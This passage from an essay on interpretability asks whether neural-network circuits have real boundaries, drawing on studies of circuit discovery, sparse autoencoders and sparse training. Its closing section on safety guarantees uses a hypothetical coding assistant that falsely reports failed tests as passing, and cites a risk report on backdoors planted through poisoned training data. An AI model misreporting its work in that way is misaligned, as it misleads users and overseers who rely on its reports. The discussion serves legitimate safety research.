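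The meaning of a low kappa depends on how accurate the circuits are. Mahale's smallest circuits, with ten edges, make up a third of the usable specifications, and circuits at the bottom of the range are right only about 51% of the time. If an answer counts as right when the correct name outscores the other one, as is usual for IOI, these circuits are performing at chance. Two such circuits will disagree about half the time whatever edges they contain. Chance performance would not be surprising in circuits that analysts chose for comprehensiveness, since removing a few edges can damage a behaviour that those edges could never produce alone. Circuits at the top of the range are right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. Mahale has shown that the circuits fail on different examples, but it is less clear that the accurate ones reach their correct answers in different ways.

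The transfer tests are better evidence, but they test only whether circuits specialise in rare or common words. In the A-or-B network, {A} and {B} would each work on every input and still be separate paths. Makou and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out several independent pathways in their models. The circuits' shared core makes a single mechanism more likely, because most of a circuit's performance comes from edges that most of the other circuits also have.

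The search methods differed too. Mahale used gradient-based attribution, whereas Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which tests edges by patching them. Makou and colleagues also tried a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes. In the four larger models, its circuits were right only 2–15% of the time, compared with 88–96% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore differ because the search had not yet found a working circuit.

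Researchers could settle much of this by taking the circuits from Mahale that perform IOI well at edge level and swapping edges between them. If edges found under one specification improve circuits found under another, the variation is probably the kind Makou and colleagues describe. If they don't, the circuits are different mechanisms, or at least separate routes to the same answer. Repeating the copying experiment with all of Mahale's options would also help, since Makou and colleagues varied the words much more thoroughly than the method.

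### Changing the question or changing the instrument

Two analysts who make different choices may find different circuits. One way to tell whether they were asking different questions is to see whether each can accept the other's circuit as the right answer to another question. If they must instead conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, they were using different methods to answer the same question.

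By this standard, the metric is usually part of the question. Asking which edges GPT-2 small needs for IOI is different from asking which edges could perform IOI alone. The contrast prompts are also part of the question, since they determine which difference the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues say the same of ablation, since an analyst who uses zero ablation is asking for whatever makes the model expect a name, while one who uses mean ablation assumes that expectation. But this covers only part of ablation's effect, because no analyst means to ask about the damage that Li and Janson traced to misleading values.

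Changing the wording of the prompts changes the analyst's question if it changes the phenomenon being studied. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fall into two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlap substantially within a group but share almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues infer that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. But they only compared edges, and did not test whether a circuit from one group could perform the task on the other group's templates. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are better evidence that some changes of wording matter.

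The threshold fits neither category well. It depends on how much of the behaviour an analyst wants to account for, which is why head D was a borderline case in the six-head example.

The remaining choices, the seed and the discovery objective, are instruments. Analysts who differ only in seed have drawn different samples of the same kind of sentence, and those who differ only in objective agree on how to score a circuit but search for a good one in different ways. In neither case do the analysts have a reason to treat their different circuits as answers to different questions.

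Mahale's table does not show what happens when only the seed varies, so it supports realists less than it first appears to. Agreement on the metric, a choice of question, reduces disagreement by 13.8 percentage points, more than any other choice, while agreement on the seed reduces it by 0.1. But the seed could still matter a great deal in combination with other choices. Suppose two switches control one light, so that flipping either changes whether it is on. Knowing the position of one switch does not help predict whether the light is on, yet flipping that switch always changes the light if the other stays fixed. A direct test of the seed would fix the metric, ablation, contrast prompts, wording and threshold, and vary only the objective and the seed. That gives up to 30 specifications for each question, and realists would have to explain any disagreement among them.

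They have some good explanations available. One is sampling error, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put at the centre of circuit discovery. If $S(e, x, x')$ is the effect of edge $e$ when the prompt is $x$ and the contrast is $x'$, researchers usually want its average over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e, x, x')].$$

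Analysts can only estimate an edge's average effect over a prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from a sample. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task and found that they vary widely from prompt to prompt. A cutoff can turn small errors in the estimated averages into large differences between circuits, because many edges near the cutoff may be included with one sample and excluded with another. Once someone has chosen $\mathcal{D}$, the average is a fact about the network, and quadrupling the number of independently sampled prompts halves the typical error in estimating it.

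Another explanation is that the search uses a poor approximation. EAP-IG changes the input in $K$ small steps and records an edge's activation $a_k$ and the gradient $g_k$ of the metric at each step. It scores the edge by the first formula below. Wu and colleagues use the second, called conductance:

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

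Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, and the metric rises in step with it up to 0.9 and then stays flat. The gradients over the two steps are 1 and 0, and the metric rises by 0.9 in total. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 0.5, while conductance gives 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that when contributions add up, conductance always ranks them correctly, while EAP-IG does not always do so. They also ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts each. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. A realist would expect this from a better instrument, although an instrument can also be consistently wrong.

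In a redundant network, two searches may also return different circuits without either being wrong. Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC often has to select between interchangeable edges, and that small differences in the sample determine which one it keeps. If both edges belong to the mechanism, a search that keeps only one has not found the mechanism's boundary.

### Is what survives across methods real?

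Realists could reply that no single specification reveals the boundary, and that the real parts of a circuit are those that recur across specifications. The standard statement of this idea is Wimsatt's (1981) *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. Something is robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree. People trust that a table is real partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place. For Wimsatt, robustness analysis means using several independent methods, finding what stays the same across them, establishing how far this agreement extends, and explaining where it fails.

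The argument for using several methods is probabilistic. If $m$ independent methods each have a probability $p$ of error, the probability that all of them are wrong is $p^m$. Three such methods that are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

Whole circuits do badly by this standard. Their median overlap of 4% is far below the agreement between sight and touch, though some of Mahale's specifications address different questions. Some parts of circuits do much better. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, 25 heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, as induction heads typically do. All 25 are in the set shared by every condition. The weights also support this mechanism, because these heads are better matched than others in their layers to read what the previous token heads write. Attention patterns, circuit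 searches and weights are reasonably independent kinds of evidence, so together they make a good case that this copying mechanism is real, even though its boundary varies between searches.

Independence is hard to establish, as Wimsatt shows with a case from evolutionary biology. Biologists with different sympathies built twelve mathematical models, and almost all implied that selection between groups would rarely matter. Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles then showed that it could overpower selection between individuals. Wade later found five unrealistic assumptions in the models that all worked against group selection, and every model made at least three of them. Most circuit searches likewise divide the network into the same heads and MLP blocks, and attribution methods approximate patching, so agreement between attribution and patching is weaker evidence than it seems.

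A lack of robustness also doesn't show that something is unreal. In *Robustness and Reality*, Eronen treats robustness as a source of justification that comes in degrees, not as a condition for being real. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick reported three odd cells among hundreds they had recorded in cats' retinas. The cells responded slowly and steadily to the level of light. Nobody else had detected them and no theory predicted them, so there was little reason to believe in a new type of cell. Decades later, researchers using several other methods found light-sensitive cells with the same properties, so the type had existed before the evidence for it was robust.

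Averaging over methods can remove something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many images of Mars to reduce noise but accidentally erased its moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each image. Because they knew Deimos existed, they adjusted the program and recovered it. Averaging could also remove a head that matters only for sentences about kisses. In the A-or-B network, if half of the searches return {A} and half return {B}, no node appears in every result, although the network needs at least one of A and B.

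Robustness also doesn't determine which methods researchers should compare. If they intersect the results of zero ablation and mean ablation on the toy network, node $c$ drops out, even though the network can't get both answers right without it. Realists should therefore keep the question fixed and vary only the instrument. This makes the distinction between question and instrument very important, but it is also easy to abuse. In the three largest Pythia models, the edges common to all conditions almost stop working under mean ablation. A realist may reply that using mean ablation changes the question, but saying this after every failure would make realism impossible to test, so realists have to decide which choices change the question before they see the results.

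The philosopher Khalili holds a stricter version, in which we may take properties to be real insofar as *only they* can be inferred from the evidence from independent methods. Agreement between methods is then not enough if the same evidence would fit a rival explanation. For circuits, this would mean showing that several methods find the same set of edges and that no other set would explain the results as well. Few studies attempt this.

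Even with the question fixed and independent methods available, an analyst has to decide how many methods must find an edge before it counts as part of the circuit. *Certified Circuits (2026)* addresses the instability of circuits by looking for guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change slightly, but the analyst still has to define "slightly". Makou and colleagues' results suggest that analysts can sometimes base these decisions partly on how the network behaves. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions leaves most circuits badly incomplete, whereas requiring three is enough for nearly full performance, and edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. A realist can cite this levelling-off as evidence of a boundary in the network. However, the boundary is specific to one task and one kind of ablation, and it encloses the edges that suffice for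 copying, which may not be all the edges that take part in it.

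## Whether networks divide into parts of their own

Nearly all the circuit searches described so far started from the heads and MLP blocks of the transformer's design and looked for the ones a behaviour needs. Realists would have a stronger case if networks also had divisions that exist before anyone picks a behaviour to explain. Such divisions would determine what kind of part a circuit should consist of, which a description of the behaviour does not.

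Herbert Simon suggested in 1962 how to recognise such divisions. In a system that he called nearly decomposable, interactions within parts are generally stronger and more frequent than interactions between them. The atoms in a molecule, for example, hold one another far more tightly than separate molecules do. To look for this in a network, researchers could estimate how strongly every two components interact, perhaps by ablating one and measuring the change in the other, and then score different ways of grouping the components. A standard score from network science is

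$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{w_g}{W} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_g}{2W}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $W$ is the total strength of all interactions, $w_g$ is the strength of those inside group $g$, and $d_g$ is the sum of each member's total interaction strength. The first term is higher when more of the interaction strength falls inside groups, and the second subtracts roughly the amount expected inside them by chance. The researcher sets $\gamma$, and higher values favour smaller groups.

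Suppose a network has four components. A and B interact with strength 10, as do C and D, and every other pair interacts with strength 1. With the grouping {A, B} and {C, D}, 83% of the total interaction strength is within groups, and this grouping scores best for any value of the resolution parameter $\gamma$ between 0.33 and 3.3. If the weak interactions have strength 4 instead, the same grouping scores best only between 0.89 and 2.2. Above that range, the best grouping puts each component in its own group, and below it, all four components form one group.

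Kaiser's objection that someone has to set a threshold therefore applies here too, but how much the threshold matters is a fact about the network. Her other objection is harder to answer. A component that interacts strongly with its neighbours would be grouped with them even if it contributed nothing to the output. Kaiser allows that interaction strength may help to mark out things like populations and ecosystems, though not the components of a mechanism. A realist can use this concession, because near-decomposability could determine the network's parts and the behaviour could then determine which of them belong to a given mechanism.

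The result also depends on what researchers count as an interaction. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a vision transformer, which classifies images, with versions from which a pruning algorithm removed 70% or 90% of the weights. The original's weights were already more modular than the same weights in shuffled order, and pruning made them more modular. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, roughly the reduction expected from pruning the whole network by those amounts. At the same fidelity to the model, the circuits in four of the pruned models had slightly more nodes than the original's. So a network's weights can look modular even though its computation doesn't divide into the same parts.

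### A neuron cut into quarters

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers such as Craver and Bechtel have no rule for telling good parts from bad ones. The paper's example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when other neurotransmitters reach it. Textbooks explain this with receptors, ion channels and the flow of sodium and calcium. Someone could instead divide the neuron into four chunks from end to end, and say that the incoming neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. This account is true and puts the causes in the right order, but it is a bad explanation.

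Franklin-Hall then shows that quarter-neurons pass the tests Craver proposed for real parts. Independent instruments can detect their properties, experimenters can change something else by changing a quarter, and quarters exist in healthy cells. They also pass the mutual manipulability test, since stimulating a quarter changes what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes each quarter.

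Craver also requires parts to have stable properties. A weak version of this requirement admits quarter-neurons, because they have some stable properties. A version that demands the *most* stable parts would admit only the basic particles of physics, and biologists would have to give up proteins, which fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also considers a compromise requiring a part's relevant properties to last in all the conditions in which the neuron still works. Quarter-neurons meet this requirement too, because each can pass the signal on for as long as the whole neuron can. A philosopher could accept whichever parts scientists use, but would then be reporting on science without explaining why its parts are good ones.

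Someone could likewise divide GPT-2 small's twelve layers into four blocks of three and explain IOI as a signal passing from block to block. Near-decomposability handles quarter-neurons better than Craver's tests do, because a cut through a neuron probably severs interactions as strong as those on either side of the cut. It is less clear that near-decomposability would favour attention heads over some other way of dividing a transformer.

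### Heads, neurons, features and weights

Interpretability researchers use at least four kinds of unit, including attention heads and neurons, which are both built into the architecture. Each head has its own calculation of where to attend. A neuron is a single number inside an MLP block. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for units that aren't built into the architecture.

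One is the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a vector $x$ of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets many of them to zero. The autoencoder is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and, in many versions, is penalised for using many features at once. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

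Another is the parameter component, a piece of the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where each piece reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small and unimportant.

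The choice of unit can move a circuit's boundary even when the behaviour stays the same. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one of a layer's six heads attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would usually call it the previous token head. But other heads in that layer also attend to the previous token. When the team removed pieces of the layer's query matrix one at a time, only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. That piece works together with one piece of the key matrix, and both extend across the heads. A circuit made of heads would contain all of the previous token head, including anything else it does, and would probably omit some of the others. If the units were parameter components instead, the circuit would contain only a thin slice of each of several heads.

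Both divisions have some merit. The heads share the computation of where to attend, but they copy different information from the position they attend to, so heads are a reasonable unit for describing the copying. Wimsatt's interactionally complex systems similarly have good divisions whose boundaries don't coincide.

Sometimes, though, a unit misrepresents the model's computation. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLP blocks with sparse features that can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests these on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can represent a computation the model does in several steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. A realist can call this an error, because the explanation leaves out the model's intermediate steps.

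Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the newer autoencoder features. This helps realists because neurons are already part of the network, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size, as they would for an autoencoder.

### Einstein, and other features that come apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of the units divides into smaller ones).

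To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two for a larger model. They then added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If an added feature helped the smaller one reconstruct the activations, it carried information that had been missing, and if it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already represented. Some features made the reconstruction worse, but others improved it, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the smallest autoencoder resembled it.

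A different problem with large dictionaries is that they can combine features the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each as its own feature. A small autoencoder can learn these six features and use two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only "blue square". Since training rewards using few features, it favours learning the combinations.

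To check whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of another. The second had only 2,304 features and used about four to describe each original. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts identified the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

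Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, which sounds like perspectivalism. But their experiments are about autoencoders, and the blue square shows that an autoencoder can combine features that the network keeps apart. The pieces also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original features, so "Einstein" may include something that its pieces leave out. Nor does a realist need the parts to be indivisible. Simon's systems have parts within parts, and molecules are no less real for containing atoms. However, the realist can no longer hope that making the dictionary bigger will eventually reveal the one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether such a list exists.

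### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by making it harder to invent parts. If the only requirement were that a few components reproduce the model's output on each input, someone could make up a separate component for every input in the training data, producing a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

The method therefore also requires that, for each input, any combination of the components counted as unimportant can be removed, wholly or partly, without damaging the output. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in some of the components meant for other inputs ruins the output. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combinations of removals. The method divides up the weights using general text, so no one has to pick a behaviour first.

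The model has 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 components, but it used only about 10,000, of which about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. In a separate test, they varied the limit from half to four times a baseline. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more features whenever their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence for realism, because the number of parts no longer depends on how many the researchers allow.

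The evidence about which parts a network divides into is much weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method again from a different random starting point and matched each component with the most similar one from the other run. The average similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.48 for what components write, 0.52 for what they read, and 0.28 for whole components. The whole-component figure is well above the 0.01 measured before training, but far from agreement. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, even though transcoders split their features as they grow.

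This weak matching also undermines another of the paper's results. Only 2.7% of components in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of transcoder features, which suggests that components don't split. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and if components from different runs often fall below that, few will have two matches whether or not they split. The steady number of components is better evidence that they don't split.

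The division between important and unimportant components isn't firm either. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could do moderate damage by removing only components that were supposed to be unimportant, producing a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect resistance to the adversary would be desirable, since it can exploit random noise in parts of the network that are barely in use. Kaiser's threshold remains, however, because components matter to varying degrees, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that future versions could offer shorter or longer descriptions depending on how much accuracy someone wants.

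Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. They think it quite possible that many different sets of components are equally faithful to the network, because a large network has many good solutions, which is also why training works so well. If so, a realist could still look for what all the good decompositions have in common.

### Do separately trained networks share mechanisms?

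If separately trained networks develop the same parts, the division into those parts is unlikely to be an artifact of one analysis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier work reporting that GPT-2 small and medium perform indirect object identification (IOI) with the same circuit, and that Pythia models of many sizes share a different one.

To compare networks this way, researchers need to know when two of them share a mechanism. The paper proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This can be tested without saying what either interpretation is. Researchers take a network and change components outside its circuit, which should produce a new network with the same mechanism. They then ask whether the original's internal representations are closer to those of this variant than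 to those of the second network. If the two networks share a mechanism, the variant should be closer only about half the time. If $p$ is the proportion of comparisons in which it is closer, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

A score of 1 means that representations can't distinguish the second network from a variant of the first, and 0 means that they always can.

The first test used transformers built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are. On IOI, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the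 two families. A score of 0.13 would mean that the variant was closer about 94% of the time.

This is reasonable evidence that networks of different sizes can share a way of performing IOI, but it supports realism about boundaries less directly. The method can't find a circuit's boundary, because researchers need a circuit first to know which components they may change. Larger Pythia models use more components for the same mechanism, so the algorithm recurs rather than a particular set of parts. Models within a family also have similar designs and training, and the low score between families shows that the behaviour alone doesn't always produce the same mechanism.

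### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

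They then tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. Nodes are very small parts, such as single neurons or single channels in an attention head. At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

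The circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections, is one of the easiest to follow in the literature. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

The circuit is still not a nearly decomposable part of the network. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may be weak or rarely active, but a researcher who counted connections without knowing the task would have little reason to draw the boundary here. Gao and colleagues are still optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without data from the task. They are less optimistic about a circuit that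 counts how deeply lists are nested, whose six channels have 283 connections. The boundary of that second circuit is hard to find until someone has picked a behaviour.

Another problem is that the method used to find these circuits can find one for a task the model doesn't perform, so its other circuits may also misdescribe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and an action, and "when" after a woman's name and an action. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

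Another of Drori's tests shows this. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with the pronoun for the first person named, "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's works just as well. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches, which differed only in their random starting points, found circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences. Some nodes also had a different meaning inside the circuit than in the full model.

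Drori attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori also mostly set the excluded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Gao and colleagues spent about a day checking each of three circuits by hand, including the string-closing circuit, so it is more trustworthy than a circuit taken straight from the search. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is less reliable as a measure of how neatly the models divide, because it depends on a search that can find circuits the model doesn't use.

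### Does sparse training reveal boundaries or create them?

In the sparse models, training helps to create the boundaries. The researchers forbid most connections, so the network can use only the few that are left. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this the main advantage of the method because it guarantees that interactions are sparse. The level of sparsity could affect what researchers conclude. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats it as one of the factors to test, with models ranging from dense to 90% sparse.

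A boundary that training created can still be real. Builders decide where to put the walls of a house, but a visitor who draws a floor plan is only recording them. Likewise, a sparse transformer lacks certain connections regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Boundary realism is therefore more plausible for these networks than for GPT-2 small, although which 9 of the 41 connections matter still depends on the task.

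Whether findings about sparsely trained networks apply to ordinary dense ones depends on why dense networks are so hard to divide. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one by packing many of the larger network's parts into the same neurons. If this is right, sparse training could reveal parts that dense networks contain in compressed form. If it is wrong, sparse training produces a different kind of network that happens to behave similarly.

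Gao and colleagues have some evidence for the first possibility. The list-counting circuit averages a signal from open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones. The researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate between their activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar test on a second task had a smaller effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the bridges' training explicitly rewarded the two models for being interchangeable. The quotation-mark experiment shows that the dense model represents the type of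 mark in a way that affects its output, but not that the rest of its circuit has the same boundary as the sparse model's.

Other results suggest caution. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of the weights in a dense model. Pruning a trained vision transformer didn't make its circuits simpler, so removing connections is not enough to expose hidden parts. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace the models people use.

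So far, there is better evidence that dense networks share functions with sparse ones than that they share boundaries. A direct test would train several sparse models from different starting points, bridge each to the same dense model, and compare their circuits. If the circuits agreed closely, and changes to them had the predicted effects in the dense model, the boundaries would probably reflect something in the dense model. If each sparse model divided the computation differently but matched the dense model equally well, the boundaries would more likely come from the sparse training.

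## What each view implies for safety guarantees

A developer who has to show that a model is safe may not care whether researchers discovered a circuit's boundary or imposed it, as long as the claims that rely on the circuit are true. Some of those claims ask much more of a boundary than others. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when the program failed them, and researchers find a circuit, C, that seems to be involved. The developer might go on to claim any of the following:

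1. C contributes to the false reports.
2. On a stated range of prompts, C is sufficient for the false reports.
3. Disabling C stops the false reports.
4. A later version of the model contains no mechanism for false reports.

### Contribution and sufficiency

A circuit can contribute to a behaviour even if researchers have drawn its boundary badly, leaving out most of the working parts and including several idle ones. To show that C contributes to false reports, the developer only has to show that changing something in C changes the reports, and that this isn't just because the change feeds misleading values to later components. Realists will take this to mean that C overlaps with the mechanism for false reports. Phenomenon perspectivalists will agree, once someone has said which reports count as false. Pattern perspectivalists will add that another researcher could attribute the same effect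 to different units, such as a direction spread over several heads, without contradicting the developer. Even hierarchy perspectivalists can accept the claim, because the effect of changing certain numbers in a network doesn't depend on which wholes anyone assigns them to. But the claim offers little reassurance, since C may account for only 1% of the false reports.

For C to be sufficient, its boundary must include enough working parts to produce the behaviour alone, but it needn't be the only such boundary or the smallest. Pattern and hierarchy perspectivalists will want to know which units the developer used, because "the rest of the network" means something different for heads than for features. Once they know the units and how the developer ablated the rest, they can treat the claim as a plain fact. Realists should be more careful than they might expect, because a search can find a circuit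 for a task that the model doesn't perform, as Drori's nonsense task showed. C may therefore be sufficient without being what the model uses.

Showing that a circuit is sufficient for a behavior also doesn't guarantee safety, because researchers test sufficiency by ablating the rest of the network, and users get the whole network. Even if a circuit that reads the test log is sufficient for honest reports, another part of the model may override it, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer. The developer needs to know that the circuit will keep the reports honest whatever the rest of the network does.

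*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to this. It uses neural network verifiers, programs that prove a statement for every input in a region instead of testing examples. Its algorithms find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or when the values patched into the rest of the network vary within a given range. If that range includes every value the rest of the network takes in normal use, the guarantee carries over to the model people use. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to attention in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, so that a statement about which tokens a head attends to most can cover a bounded set of inputs and not just one prompt.

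### Disabling a circuit

Disabling C will stop the false reports only if C's boundary includes every route by which the network could produce them, even routes that do nothing until another one fails. Many claims that disabling a circuit will stop a behavior are therefore false because of redundancy, as in the A-or-B network or the backup heads of GPT-2 small. Even if a developer is right that C is sufficient, disabling it may not help.

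Realists can say that C was only part of the mechanism, and that disabling the whole mechanism would have worked. This is true almost by definition if the mechanism includes every possible route to the false reports, but it doesn't help the developer find out whether C is the whole mechanism. Phenomenon perspectivalists will say that the developer confused what produces the false reports now with what could produce them after an intervention. For pattern perspectivalists, the choice of units matters more here than it did for contribution, because two descriptions that predict the model equally well may differ in how much useful behaviour would be lost if the developer removed the units they describe. Hierarchy perspectivalists will ask the developer to say exactly which values to change, and to what.

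The developer can also avoid the question of boundaries by claiming only that the whole network, with C disabled, makes no false reports on the stated prompts. Someone can test that directly, without asking whether C was the right circuit. But it is hard to show that the network never makes a false report across any large range of prompts. The evidence also no longer applies if anyone trains the network further, since training might create a new route to false reports.

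### Showing that a mechanism is absent

The developer could try to show that a model contains no mechanism for false reports by surveying all of its mechanisms. Under realism, the mechanisms are there to be counted, which seems to help. But the survey would never end if every sufficiently specified phenomenon has its own mechanism, because there would be as many mechanisms as phenomena someone could specify.

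Realists who think that a network has parts of its own are better off, since they could start from a finite list of those parts. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model into about 10,000 components. But those can still form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, and a mechanism may need many more than three components. A survey of these combinations would also have to use the right components, and two runs of the method didn't find the same ones.

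Perspectivalists will have other objections. A phenomenon perspectivalist will ask whether "the tests look fine" counts as a false report if the model never ran the tests, because a model may lack a mechanism for one kind of false report but have one for another. A pattern perspectivalist will point out that a mechanism missing from a list of heads can still exist as a direction spread over several of them. A hierarchy perspectivalist will say that "all the mechanisms in the model" doesn't refer to anything definite until someone chooses how to divide up the model. On either of the last two views, the developer would do better to make a claim about the model's outputs.

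The alternative to a survey is to specify the phenomenon precisely enough that someone can check for its absence. Sometimes the architecture rules the phenomenon out. GPT-2 small processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so in a single pass it has no mechanism for using a word 2,000 tokens back, and we can know this without finding a circuit. In other cases, we can test every input. A network that reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, which a computer can easily run through. But GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible prompts of just four tokens. Checking them all at a million prompts a second would take about 200,000 years.

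The architecture does not rule out most of the behaviours that worry developers, and these behaviours are not confined to a few inputs. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers whether a model might act on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. It says it is "not aware of any means of fully ruling out" new forms of this in scenarios it hasn't tested. It expects backdoors, which someone could plant by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch. Anthropic therefore assumes that rare forms of such misalignment may exist and argues that other safeguards would limit the harm.

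### Does perspectivalism make guarantees subjective?

If a circuit's boundary depends on the explainer, a guarantee about the circuit may seem to depend on the explainer too. A guarantee that holds only from the developer's perspective is useless to a regulator.

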